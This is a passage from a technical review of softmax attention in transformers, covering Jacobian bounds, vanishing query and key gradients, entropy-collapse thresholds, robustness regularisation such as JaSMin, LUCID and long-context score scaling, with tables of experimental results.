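The proof uses the pattern of score changes, with entries y_i, that moves the attention weights most. The Jacobian multiplies this pattern by α, the Jacobian's norm, so p_i(y_i − m) = αy_i for every token, where m is the average of y under the attention weights. Summing over tokens shows that the y_i add up to zero. A standard eigenvalue theorem places α between p₂ and p₁, so the pattern raises the leading token's score and lowers all the others (or the reverse, which makes no difference).

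For the leading token, the equation gives α = p₁(1 − m/y₁). The other entries add up to −y₁, and their tokens each have weight at most p₂, so m is at least (p₁ − p₂)y₁. Substituting this into the expression for α gives the bound.

The bound is exact when the two largest attention weights are equal, or when all the weights below the largest are equal. Its maximum is 1/2, which matches Nair's constant. A simpler bound, p₁ alone, is very loose for sharp attention because it equals 1 for a one-hot row, whose true norm is zero.

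In ViT-L, the two-weight bound had a mean relative error of 0.035, meaning it was 3.5% too high on average. Two older bounds had mean relative errors of 0.85 and 20.19, so the looser one was on average about 21 times the true value.

### From the weights to the whole layer

The group also limited the derivative of a head's output with respect to its input. Its norm is at most

‖W_V‖ × (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ × the largest norm of diag(p) − ppᵀ over the rows)

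where A is W_Q W_Kᵀ/√d. The term with ‖P‖ covers the value route, in which the attention weights stay fixed. The rest covers the score route. The input norm ‖X‖ appears twice there because the token vectors supply both the other half of each dot product and the values that the head averages. The factor of 2 arises because changing a token's vector changes both its query and its key.

The table applies the bound to an invented head with 197 tokens, ‖W_V‖ = 1 and ‖X‖²‖A‖ = 20.

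| Attention pattern | ‖P‖ | Largest Jacobian norm | Bound for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row uniform | 1 | 0.005 | 1.2 |
| One row split equally between two tokens, the rest uniform | 1 | 0.5 | 21 |
| Every token attends only to itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every token attends to the same token | 14 | 0 | 14 |

A single tied row is enough to raise the bound from 1.2 to 21. The average entropy hardly changes, so it can't reveal the problem.

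Earlier bounds did not depend on the attention weights. One, from a robustness method called Specformer, contains the factor N(N + 1), which is about 39,000 for 197 tokens. Yudin and colleagues also compared the bounds in the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B, using 100 images of 1,500 tokens each, and theirs was again the lowest. They did not compute the true norm in that model because it would have taken too much computation, so it is unclear how close their bound is to the true value.

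The factor ‖X‖² is a weak point for long inputs because it grows in proportion to N when all the token vectors are alike. The group proved a variant that grows only with √N, but it omits the softmax Jacobian and so loses most of the information about how the head distributes its attention.

### Where the query and key gradients fade

The group's limits on the gradients for W_Q and W_K contain the same Jacobian norm, which is small near both uniform and one-hot attention. Both cases follow from the rate at which the head's output o changes with one score:

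∂o/∂s_j = p_j(v_j − o)/τ

If a row is one-hot, every token but the leader has p_j = 0, and the leader has v_j = o, so changing any score slightly has no effect on the output. If a thousand tokens share the weight equally, each score has an effect, but a small one, because p_j is only 0.001.

Many small effects can still add up. Suppose the query is a single number, currently zero, and half the tokens have a key and value of +1 while the other half have −1. Attention is uniform and the Jacobian norm is 1/N, but at τ = 1 a small increase in the query raises the output by the same amount, however large N is. If instead one token has a key and value of 1 and all the others have 0, the output rises by only about 1/N as much. Uniform attention therefore makes it hard to learn to find one rare token, but not necessarily to learn to tell two large groups apart.

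Giorlandino and Goldt found a related problem in untrained networks. With small query and key weights, attention is nearly uniform and the gradients for those weights vanish as the input gets longer. With large weights, the network starts in entropy collapse. Transformers do train, even though neither starting point looks trainable. Giorlandino and Goldt attribute this to updates that soon break the symmetry between tokens assumed in their derivation, so the gradients vanish only at initialisation.

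The value route behaves differently, since its limit grows towards √N when every query attends to the same token. For less extreme cases, Yudin and colleagues show that the norm of P is at most the square root of the total attention weight on the token that receives the most. If one token gets half the weight from each of 197 queries, that total is 98.5 and the norm is at most about 9.9.

A saturated head can therefore receive a strong gradient for its values and almost none for its queries and keys. Training can then change what information the head copies from the token it attends to, but hardly which token it attends to.

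*Echo* makes the stronger claim that a single low-entropy attention layer can restrict the gradient to every earlier layer. This would follow if gradients had to pass through the attention scores, but they can also pass through the values and the skip connections.

### Sharpening concentrates sensitivity on near-ties

A vanishing Jacobian seems to conflict with the GPT-2 measurements, in which lower temperatures made attention more sensitive. But, as the earlier two-token example showed, sharpening raises sensitivity near a tie and lowers it elsewhere. If two tokens' scores differ by Δ and the head multiplies both scores by s, the weights respond to changes in the original scores with a norm of

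2s·p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−sΔ))

| Gap between the scores, Δ | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |

A little more sharpening raises sensitivity when the leading token has less than about 82% of the weight, and lowers it above that.

The total sensitivity over all possible gaps is the same for every s, so sharpening only concentrates it in a narrower range. With s = 1, sensitivity stays above half its peak for gaps of up to 1.76, and with s = 5 for gaps of up to 0.35. If the gaps in real inputs were spread evenly over a wide range, the average sensitivity would stay level, but the average of its square would grow in proportion to s. Most inputs would produce almost no gradient through the scores, and a few would produce a very large one.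 This pattern could plausibly cause loss spikes, but the calculation treats the gaps as fixed, whereas training changes them. When training shifts a head's attention toward one token, the gap usually widens and moves away from the sensitive range.

### The price of lower sensitivity

Yudin and colleagues turned their two-weight bound into a training penalty called JaSMin (Jacobian softmax norm minimisation). For each head, the basic version takes the logarithm of the largest row bound, multiplies it by a strength λ and adds the result to the loss. They also tried averaging over the rows.

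The basic penalty does not favour flat attention over sharp attention. The bound can fall to 0.1 only if the top token gets less than about 11% of the weight or more than about 89%. A second version penalises the ratio between the bound and the same expression for the kth-largest weight, p_k(1 − p_k + p_(k+1)). With k = 10, this pushes each row to divide its weight equally among at least ten tokens. In practice, JaSMin made the attention maps flatter.

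The group fine-tuned a ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet, for 40 epochs on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the model's gradients to find harmful changes to an image. The attack took four steps and could change each colour value by at most 4/255 of its range.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
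|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.05% | 13.11% |
| JaSMin, basic version, λ = 0.01 | 88.83% | 18.90% |
| JaSMin, ratio version with k = 10, λ = 0.001 | 91.08% | 15.47% |

The stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack by 5.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. The weaker one raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 points with no measurable loss on clean images, so a modest reduction in sensitivity appears not to hurt clean accuracy on this task. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the ratio version with the same settings raised accuracy under attack from 19.7% to 26.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 98.2%.

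Pushing attention to be flatter worked less well. With k = 30 and λ = 0.01, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped to 86.5%, and accuracy under attack was only 14.4%. Specformer, which penalises the norms of W_Q, W_K and W_V regardless of the attention weights, reached at most 14.3% under attack across the settings the group tested, with 90.9% on clean images.

Some of the gain under PGD may not reflect real robustness, because a penalty that shrinks gradients can weaken a gradient-based attack even if harmful changes to the image still exist. Under AutoAttack, a more severe test, with half the allowed change, the standard model in the paper's sweep kept 2.1% accuracy, the basic JaSMin model 3.8% and the ratio model 2.5%. None of these models is robust in practice. The network's Jacobian norms are better evidence that JaSMin works as intended. JaSMin clearly lowered them on the test images,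 while Specformer hardly changed their mean.

The ratio penalty at λ = 0.001 did not make the gradients for W_Q and W_K vanish during training. At λ = 0.1, the gradients behaved very differently and the model classified images poorly. But all these models had already learned which tokens to attend to during their ImageNet training. A model trained from scratch has to learn this first, and small gradients should hinder it most at that stage.

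### Delayed learning with flat attention

Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, studied this problem with a two-step image puzzle. Two quarters of each image each show a handwritten 1 or 2, and the other two each show an item of clothing. If the digits match, the model must name the item at the top right. Otherwise, it must name the one at the bottom left. The model is trained only on the final answer, so it has to learn on its own that the digits matter.

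Their small vision transformer, with seven layers, quickly learned to recognise clothing but chose between the two items at random. Its accuracy stayed on a plateau, often for more than a hundred epochs, and then suddenly jumped, which the group called a "Eureka-moment". Three of ten runs did not reach this jump within 300 epochs, whereas a convolutional network of similar size solved the task by the third epoch.

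Simple classifiers trained on the transformer's internal vectors could identify each digit in every layer, so the information was available. But in the runs that failed, the model gave the digits small, nearly equal attention weights. In the first layer, the gradients for W_Q and W_K were 3 to 10 times smaller than those for W_V. The expression p_j(v_j − o)/τ accounts for this well, because a tiny attention weight produces a tiny gradient, even for a token the model needs to solve the task.

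If flat attention was the cause, sharper attention should help. The group varied the temperature, which divides the raw dot products, so its normal value is 8. They also tested NormSoftmax, which divides the scores by their measured spread when this is smaller than the usual temperature. This amplifies scores that are nearly equal. The average epochs in the table include only successful runs.

| Attention | Runs with a jump | Average epoch of the jump | Runs with a jump across nine learning-rate schedules |
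|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 40 | 3 of 10 | 175 | not tested |
| Temperature 13.3 | 6 of 10 | 181 | not tested |
| Temperature 8 | 7 of 10 | 207 | 4 of 36 |
| Temperature 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 | 20 of 36 |
| Temperature rising from 1/3 to 8 | 10 of 10 | 74 | 25 of 36 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 | 36 of 36 |

In the last column, sharper attention made training less dependent on the learning rate. The column counts runs that solved the puzzle, not runs that avoided divergence, so this result doesn't contradict the Apple experiments. It also shows that "stable" training can fail because the model isn't learning.

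Lowering the temperature also enlarges the gradients directly, through the factor 1/τ. To check whether gradient size alone was the problem, Hoffmann and colleagues kept the normal temperature and rescaled the gradients for W_Q, W_K and W_V to the same norm. All ten runs then succeeded, at epoch 119 on average, but only 5 of 36 runs succeeded across the different schedules. In a harder version of the puzzle, where digits and clothing could swap places, rescaling failed in all four runs, while NormSoftmax succeeded in three. Most of the gradient comes from the clothing and little from the digits, and rescaling a whole matrix's gradient can't correct that imbalance.

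The gradients were small but not zero, and with 3,000 epochs of training the standard model solved the original puzzle in every run. These results, first released in 2023, show that overly uniform attention can slow training, but they come mostly from very small models and are weak evidence about what current transformers can learn. With NormSoftmax, a sudden improvement in RoBERTa's language-model training on Wikipedia also came earlier, so the effect is not limited to puzzles.

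### Saturation and LUCID

At the other extreme, growing query and key weights can saturate the softmax, so that one token gets nearly all the attention. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) proves that the softmax cannot saturate completely if the columns of W_Q and W_K are orthonormal and the inputs have bounded norm. The Jacobian then stays bounded away from zero. Under a looser constraint that lets the largest singular values grow, the Jacobian can get arbitrarily close to zero.

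However, the constant may be too small to matter. Token vectors with 768 coordinates of unit size have length √768, and with 64-coordinate heads the constraint still permits scores of up to 96, which can make a row effectively one-hot.

An unusual input can also cause saturation without any further training. *SSA* (2025) describes transformers that infer a rule from numerical examples in their input. A very large number produces a long embedding vector, which can draw nearly all the attention whether or not it is relevant. A long key gets a high score only if it points in roughly the same direction as the query, although *SSA* treats the effect as inevitable.

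Duvvuri, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, tried to get the benefit of sharp attention without saturating the softmax. They argue that heads often retrieve the wrong information because different tokens have similar keys. Instead of lowering the temperature, they leave the attention weights alone and change the values. LUCID goes through the tokens in order and subtracts from each value the corrected values of earlier tokens, in proportion to how similar their keys are:

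y_t = v_t − Σ_{i<t} exp(√d(c_ti − 1)) y_i

Here c_ti is the cosine of the angle between keys t and i. The head then averages the corrected values y with its ordinary softmax weights. In a head with 64 coordinates, two keys have a similarity of 0.45 if their cosine is 0.9 and 0.02 if it is 0.5.

Suppose two tokens have keys with a cosine of 0.9, and a query gives the earlier one 40% of the weight and the later one 60%. The output is 0.4v₁ + 0.6(v₂ − 0.45v₁), or 0.13v₁ + 0.6v₂. The later token's share of the output rises from 60% to 82%, but the softmax Jacobian still has a norm of 0.48, close to its maximum.

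The correction is asymmetrical. If the earlier token starts with 60% of the attention and the later one with 40%, the earlier token's share falls to 51%. LUCID therefore shifts attention towards newer information when keys are similar, which helps if a later token updates an earlier one but could hurt if both matter.

In a small experiment, the group trained a one-layer transformer to copy a sequence of ten digits, then switched the task to computing running averages. To copy, each token must attend to itself, while averaging requires it to spread its attention over all the earlier tokens as well. With standard softmax, the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian fell about a thousandfold while the model learned to copy, and its loss stayed high after the switch. The LUCID model kept a much larger Jacobian and learned to average within a few thousand steps.

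This is the most direct demonstration here of a head that becomes too sharp to learn something new, although it comes from a toy model. Duvvuri and colleagues' supporting theorem adds little. It guarantees that LUCID has a non-zero gradient only if the softmax weights are not one-hot and the keys meet a mild condition. Ordinary attention also has a non-zero gradient under those assumptions, and the theorem does not show that LUCID's is larger.

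They also trained language models with about 1 billion parameters on 2,048-token sequences, then briefly on sequences of 65,536 tokens. The table shows how often the models retrieved one or several facts hidden in a long text.

| Length of text (tokens) | One fact, softmax | One fact, LUCID | Several facts, softmax | Several facts, LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 47.5% | 68.6% | 37.4% | 51.4% |
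| 6K | 32.5% | 68.2% | 26.0% | 40.4% |
| 8K | 19.3% | 50.2% | 23.2% | 33.2% |
| 16K | 2.0% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| 32K | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 64K | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

LUCID helped most at 6K tokens when there was one fact to find, and made no difference at 64K, where both models failed. Giving the softmax model 10% more training steps did not close the gap, even though LUCID added at most 5.5% to training time.

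LUCID beat standard attention on all six measures of question answering and summarising. However, PaTH, a method that changes how attention encodes position, did about as well as LUCID on several of these measures without correcting the values.

Better gradient flow may not be the cause of the retrieval gains. The group did not report Jacobians or query and key gradients for the large models, and removing overlap between similar keys could improve retrieval without improving the gradients. A softmax model with a lower temperature would be a useful control, since Ram and colleagues found that moderate sharpening improved accuracy without any such correction.

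LUCID also takes little compute only when each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because the model can then correct the values one after another. In a vision transformer, where every patch attends to every other, the model would have to solve for all the corrected values together, which takes much more compute.

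## A 60-layer BERT and the threshold between uniform and one-hot attention

A model's attention can be too sharp or too flat before training starts, depending on the size of its random initial weights. Giorlandino and Goldt calculated the boundary between the two for models like BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in masked words from the text before and after them. They then trained models on either side of that boundary.

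### The Random Energy Model

Their calculation is based on the Random Energy Model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981. The model describes a material with a huge number of possible states, each with a random energy. A state's probability is an exponential function of its energy, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all states. This is the softmax formula, with states in place of tokens and energies in place of scores. A hot material moves among a vast number of states, but below a critical temperature it freezes into a few.

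Random query and key matrices produce approximately normally distributed scores. Suppose N tokens have scores with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Roughly N exp(−s²/(2σ²)) of the scores lie near s, and each adds about e^s to the softmax denominator. Together they add about N exp(s − s²/(2σ²)), which is largest at s = σ².

But the highest of N scores is only about σ√(2 log N). If σ is below √(2 log N), many tokens have scores near σ² and share most of the weight. Above that threshold, no token scores as high as σ², and the few top tokens take most of the weight. For 1,024 tokens, the threshold is a standard deviation of about 3.7.

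Attention just below the threshold is far from uniform. Hong and Lee's approximation for the entropy, log N − σ²/2, reaches zero at the threshold. For 1,024 tokens and σ = 2, no token dominates but most get very little weight, and the approximation gives the same entropy as 139 tokens sharing the weight equally.

The threshold of 3.7 applies to unrelated token vectors of standard length. If the vectors resemble one another, the scores in a row share a component that softmax ignores, so σ must be larger before attention concentrates. With a cosine similarity of 0.5 between tokens, the threshold for 1,024 tokens rises to about 5.3.

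Giorlandino and Goldt measure concentration with the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the squared weights in a row. The ratio is 1/N for a uniform row and 1 for a one-hot row, so its reciprocal is another rough count of the tokens that matter. They show that, for very long inputs, the average ratio is zero below the threshold and 1 − 1/r above it, where r is σ divided by the threshold. The average is 0.21 at r = 1.27, or about five tokens, and reaches 0.9 only at r = 10. Attention therefore starts to concentrate at the threshold but becomes nearly one-hot only far above it.

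### Rank collapse and skip connections

Below the threshold, the risk is rank collapse. If every query attends almost uniformly, every token receives nearly the same average, so the outputs are nearly identical. In the stacks of pure attention layers that Dong and colleagues studied, the tokens converge at a doubly exponential rate, so the number of decimal places to which they agree grows exponentially with depth.

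Skip connections slow the collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt multiply the one around attention by a strength α, which is normally 1. Let ρ be the average cosine similarity between tokens. With near-uniform attention, their update rule implies that each attention layer multiplies ρ/(1 − ρ) by

1 + v/α²

where v is the scale of the initial value weights, 0.2 in their experiments. The table applies this to 60 layers, starting from a similarity of 0.01. It leaves out the feed-forward layers, which raise the similarity further.

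| Strength α | Factor per layer | Factor over 60 layers | Final similarity | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 56,000 | 0.998 | Failed |
| 1.5 | 1.09 | 166 | 0.63 | Learned |
| 2 | 1.05 | 19 | 0.16 | Learned |

The last column comes from real runs, in which the group trained 60-layer BERT-style models for one epoch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with 15% of the tokens masked. The models had standard initial weights, which by the group's estimate put σ at 1% to 2% of the threshold.

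Giorlandino and Goldt show both dangers in a trainability diagram, which plots the size of the initial query and key weights against the strength of the skip connections. Entropy collapse occurs when the weights are above the threshold, however strong the skip connections are. For weights below the threshold, the diagram shows the weakest skip connections that keep tokens distinct through all 60 layers. Deeper models need stronger skip connections, but the threshold for entropy collapse doesn't change with depth.

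To test the other side of the diagram, the group trained models with σ at 1.27 times the threshold. These failed at all three strengths, because a skip connection preserves a token's vector but does not spread out its attention. A figure caption implies that these models also had 60 layers, but the appendix gives 12. The group chose a shallower model so that rank collapse could not explain the failure.

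The threshold isn't absolute. In a one-layer model, large initial weights quickly drove entropy to near zero and the model learned poorly, but cutting the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0001 partly prevented this. The 12-layer models failed even at the lower rate.

Standard weights start so far below the threshold that few ordinary models risk entropy collapse at initialisation. The collapse in the Apple experiments developed during training, which this theory doesn't cover. The theory's predictions about skip connections are probably more useful in practice. It also predicts that rank collapse sets in much later when layer normalisation comes before each block than when it comes after, as it does in BERT.

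Another remedy is to subtract the average value vector from the attention output, which removes the part that all tokens share. In a preliminary test, a 30-layer model with this change learned on TinyStories, whereas the standard version failed.

### Query gradients below the threshold

Giorlandino and Goldt derived the vanishing gradients for W_Q and W_K at small initial weights from a formula for the expected squared gradient, whose main factor should be

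Σ p_i² − 2 Σ p_i³ + (Σ p_i²)²

This is the sum of the squared entries of diag(p) − ppᵀ, the softmax Jacobian at τ = 1. It is 1/4 for a two-way tie, about 1/N for a uniform row, and zero for a one-hot row. Below the threshold, every term shrinks to zero as N grows.

An error in the last term of the published formula makes that term disappear when the tokens are unrelated. The formula then gives a negative squared gradient for a one-hot row, which is impossible. The error doesn't affect the conclusion about small weights.

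The transition is sharp only for infinitely long inputs and is gradual at real lengths. In measurements with 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the gradients approached zero only below about half the threshold. For Hong and Lee's 200 random keys, the threshold is at σ of about 3.3, but at σ = 4 the softmax still spread its weight over the equivalent of ten tokens.

The theory also assumes that every token can attend to every other. In models that process text from left to right, early tokens can attend to only a few others. In a test of a 50-layer model of this kind on sequences of about 200 tokens, the predictions fitted the last 50 tokens well but not the first 50.

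Above all, the theory is about random weights, but a trained head can be just as sharp while attending to useful tokens. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that later-layer heads in the trained language model Pythia-12B are in the concentrated regime, and that some have extremely low entropy. So crossing the threshold during training doesn't by itself ruin a model.

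### Why attention fades in long contexts

A trained head may have the opposite problem, with attention that is sharp on short inputs but spreads out on longer ones. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this must eventually happen if the scores are bounded. Suppose each of N tokens has a score between m and M, and let δ = M − m. At τ = 1, a token's exponential is at most e^M and the softmax total is at least N e^m, so the token's weight is at most e^δ/N. By the same argument, it is at least e^(−δ)/N, so every weight is of order 1/N.

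They also showed that the scores in a transformer are bounded if its inputs come from a finite vocabulary. The vectors entering the first layer then have limited size, and each layer turns bounded vectors into bounded vectors. (QK-Norm limits the scores more directly.)

How soon this fading matters depends on δ. When Google's Gemma 2B processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.7 across its heads and reached 14.8 in one. At δ = 5.7, a single token can get at most about 7% of the weight among 4,000 tokens and 0.03% among a million. At δ = 14.8, it can get more than 70% among a million. Fading is inevitable in theory, but it may not occur in the sharpest heads at any length now in use.

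Fading can also start early. Veličković and colleagues trained a small one-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The model attended sharply to the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the set size.

### A multiplier that grows with log N

To keep attention sharp, a head can multiply its scores by a number that grows with the context. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, worked out how fast it should grow in a simplified model. There, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and every vector has length 1. A token's score is 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, and the head multiplies all scores by γ log N. Since e^(γ log N) = N^γ, the weight a token gives itself is

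N^γ / (N^γ + (N − 1)N^(γρ))

As N grows, the first term in the denominator dominates if γ is above 1/(1 − ρ), and the second dominates if γ is below it. At ρ = 0.5, the critical value of γ is 2. The last column of the table instead fixes the multiplier at 13.9, its critical value for 1,024 tokens.

| Tokens | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | Fixed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.030 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
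| 32,768 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Below the critical value, all tokens receive nearly the same average, and without a skip connection their cosine similarity rises to 1 in one layer. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so the layer copies its input. At the critical value, the similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

The derivative of the layer's output with respect to its input follows the same pattern, vanishing below the critical value but not above it. Above that value, it doesn't vanish only because the layer passes each token through unchanged. The tokens exchange no information there, so a nonvanishing gradient doesn't show that attention is doing anything useful.

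When all similarities are equal, no other token is more relevant than the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore also analysed tokens with a limited number of close matches, and proved that a useful middle phase exists. Suppose that, among 10,000 tokens, one has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with 100 others and 0.2 with the rest. At γ = 0.5, the irrelevant tokens together get 86% of its attention weight. At γ = 1.5, the 100 relevant tokens get about 84%. At γ = 4, 94% goes to the token itself.

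The paper presents this result as justifying several existing methods, including YaRN, which extends the context of trained language models. However, it lists YaRN's multiplier as proportional to (log N)². In the paper's model, such a multiplier would eventually pass the critical value and leave each token attending only to itself.

### Two scales for two kinds of score

Giorlandino and Goldt found a threshold proportional to √(log N), while Chen and colleagues found one proportional to log N. The results are compatible because the first threshold applies to the standard deviation of random scores, and the second applies to a multiplier on scores whose gaps stay the same at every context length.

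With fixed gaps, any growth in the top score's lead has to come from the multiplier. With random scores, the gap between the top score and the average also grows with N, because a larger sample contains more extreme values. The highest of N normal scores lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. At the threshold, the standard deviation is also √(2 log N), so the top score exceeds the average by about 2 log N. In both models, the top score's lead therefore has to grow in proportion to log N.

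Each rule works poorly in the other's setting. For 1,024 tokens, log N is 6.9. Multiplying normal scores of unit standard deviation by 6.9 takes them well past their threshold of 3.7, and the average participation ratio becomes 0.46, or about two tokens. Multiplying the fixed scores with ρ = 0.5 by only 3.7 leaves the top token with 0.6% of the weight.

The purposes differ too. Giorlandino and Goldt treat the threshold as an upper limit on random weights at the start of training, while Chen and colleagues want to keep attention selective as the context grows.

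The rate depends on how the scores are arranged. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places random keys on a sphere in d dimensions and finds a critical multiplier proportional to N^(2/(d − 1)). As N grows, more keys land close to the query, and separating them takes a larger multiplier. If d is 64, going from 1,024 to about a million tokens raises this multiplier by only 25%, while log N doubles. If the keys effectively occupy only five dimensions, the multiplier rises 32-fold.

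Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, give a general rule for the critical multiplier, based on how many tokens score close to the top token. For each gap t, one counts the tokens whose scores are within t of the top score, including the top token, and divides the logarithm of the count by t. The critical multiplier is the largest result over all gaps. If 10 tokens are within 1 of the top score and 1,000 are within 5, the results are 2.3 and 1.4, so the smaller of these two gaps determines the multiplier. If every other token scores 1 − ρ below the top, the rule gives log N/(1 − ρ), in agreement with Chen and colleagues.

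Entropy provably falls to zero if the multiplier grows much faster than this scale, and the difference between the two largest weights vanishes if the multiplier grows much more slowly. The proof doesn't assume random scores or untrained weights, so it can apply to trained heads. But it only gives the rate of growth as N becomes large, and setting the multiplier for a real head also requires the right constant.

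### Tests of length-dependent scaling

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) tested Scalable-Softmax, which multiplies attention scores by s log N, where s is learned. With this multiplier, attention focuses on the top token at any length if that token's score exceeds the others by more than about 1/s. This is the same condition as γ > 1/(1 − ρ) in the simplified model.

He trained 162-million-parameter language models on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Scalable-Softmax lowered the training loss by only about 0.008, but it helped much more on longer texts. The model's loss stayed low up to about ten times the training length, and after fine-tuning on question answering it could still find a seven-digit number hidden in texts of that length. The standard model could not do this beyond short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, its heads placed almost no attention on the number.

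Some of this gap may come from a change to the position encoding. To let the models read longer texts, Nakanishi changed one of the encoding's settings by a factor of 50 without further training. The standard model then performed worse even on short texts, so it also handled the new encoding less well. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that Scalable-Softmax improved retrieval from long texts with almost every position encoding it tested, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on one encoding.

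Switching to Scalable-Softmax late in training worked less well than using it from the start. When Nakanishi switched for the last 25,000 of 200,000 steps, the loss on long texts came close, but retrieval remained far worse. The heads probably need to learn suitable scores along with the multiplier. Adding a learned constant to s log N lowered the training loss further but harmed retrieval, so a better fit at the training length did not carry over to longer texts.

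The multiplier could also help by making attention sharper at every length. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tests this in a model that mixes softmax attention with layers that need less compute. Without scaling, the model retrieved information poorly beyond its training length. A constant multiplier of 1.5 helped, and a multiplier that grew with the logarithm of the token's position helped more. Sharper attention at every length therefore accounts for only part of the gain.

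Such multipliers can change slowly. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses log(4,000 + p)/log 4,000 for the token at position p, in models trained on 4,096-token sequences. This multiplier rises from 1 at the start of the text to only about 1.5 at position 262,144.

Logarithmic growth isn't always the best choice. Hayase and Karakida varied the exponent x in a multiplier proportional to (log N)^x. For Qwen-7B-Chat, on texts longer than its 8,192-token training length, x between 2 and 2.5 gave the best predictions. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model that learned a separate multiplier for each context length up to 1,024, and the learned multipliers followed the same formula with x between 0.4 and 0.5.

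The second result conflicts less with Nakanishi's work than it seems. In a similar experiment, he fitted the learned multipliers with a logarithm plus a constant, while Hayase and Karakida left the constant out. From 64 to 1,024 tokens, log N + 5 and (log N)^0.52 both grow by a factor of about 1.30, so both could fit the same data. The result is still a fair objection to Scalable-Softmax itself, which has no constant.

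None of these tests shows how length-dependent scaling affects training stability. Nakanishi trained at a single learning rate and clipped the gradients. With s log N scaling, lengthening the context from 1,024 to 10,240 tokens raises a head's sensitivity at a tie by only a third. A sweep of learning rates at several context lengths would show whether that increase affects stability.

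## Distance-based and sigmoid attention

Scaling the scores by context length adjusts how sharp attention is but keeps the same attention function. Two other designs limit sensitivity by changing the function. One scores tokens by distance instead of dot product, and the other replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each token.

### Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

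Softmax has a global Lipschitz constant of 1/2 at τ = 1, but an attention layer's sensitivity also depends on the size of the keys and values. Doubling the other tokens' vectors doubles their keys and values, so the output can respond four times as strongly to a change in one token's query.

The proof by Kim and colleagues is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the query, key and value matrices are all 1. Suppose token i is 0. All its scores are then 0, its attention is uniform, and its output is the average of the N tokens. If token i changes by a small δ, the score of token j changes by x_j δ. Passing these changes through the softmax Jacobian gives the derivative of the output:

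1/N + Var(x)

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens. For the tokens 0, R and −R, this is 1/3 + 2R²/3, or 1 when R = 1 and 6,667 when R = 100. The softmax Jacobian is the same in both cases. Only the other tokens have grown, and nothing in the formula limits how far they can grow.

In practice, layer normalisation limits the length of the input vectors, and Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, proved that attention's Lipschitz constant is then finite. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, showed that for N vectors of length at most R, the constant grows no faster than R²√N. In a trained BERT, on passages of up to 100 tokens, they found that local sensitivity grew more slowly, roughly as N^(1/4).

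### Attention by distance

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, divided by √d. Expanding the square gives

−‖q − k‖² = 2q·k − ‖k‖² − ‖q‖²

Softmax ignores the last term because it is the same for every token in the row. Distance-based attention is therefore dot-product attention with doubled scores and a penalty on long keys. In the example with tokens 0, R and −R, the penalty takes weight away from the distant tokens faster than their values grow:

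| R | Derivative with dot products | Derivative with distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.0 |

The guarantee holds only if each head uses the same matrix for queries and keys. A token's query then equals its own key, so no single distant token can receive a comparable attention weight. With separate matrices, a token's query can be far from its own key and equally far from another token's, which allows ties between distant tokens again. Even with a shared matrix, many distant tokens can together outweigh one near token, so the bound still grows with N, roughly as log N when one measures changes by the largest coordinate.

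Tying the query and key matrices makes each token's query identical to its own key. No other token's key can be closer to that query, so a head can never give another token more than half the attention weight.

To measure how these changes affect performance, the group trained small character-level language models on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. With a tuned learning-rate schedule, switching from dot products to distances made almost no difference. Tying the matrices raised the loss slightly, and adding parameters to compensate did not help. The group also divided each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound, so that the layer always shrank differences between inputs. This made the models noticeably worse at any given depth, though adding layers recovered most of the lost performance.

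With a fixed learning rate, the restrictions had a clearer benefit. The table gives the best test loss during training; lower is better.

| Layers | Dot product | Distance, tied | Distance, tied and divided by bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
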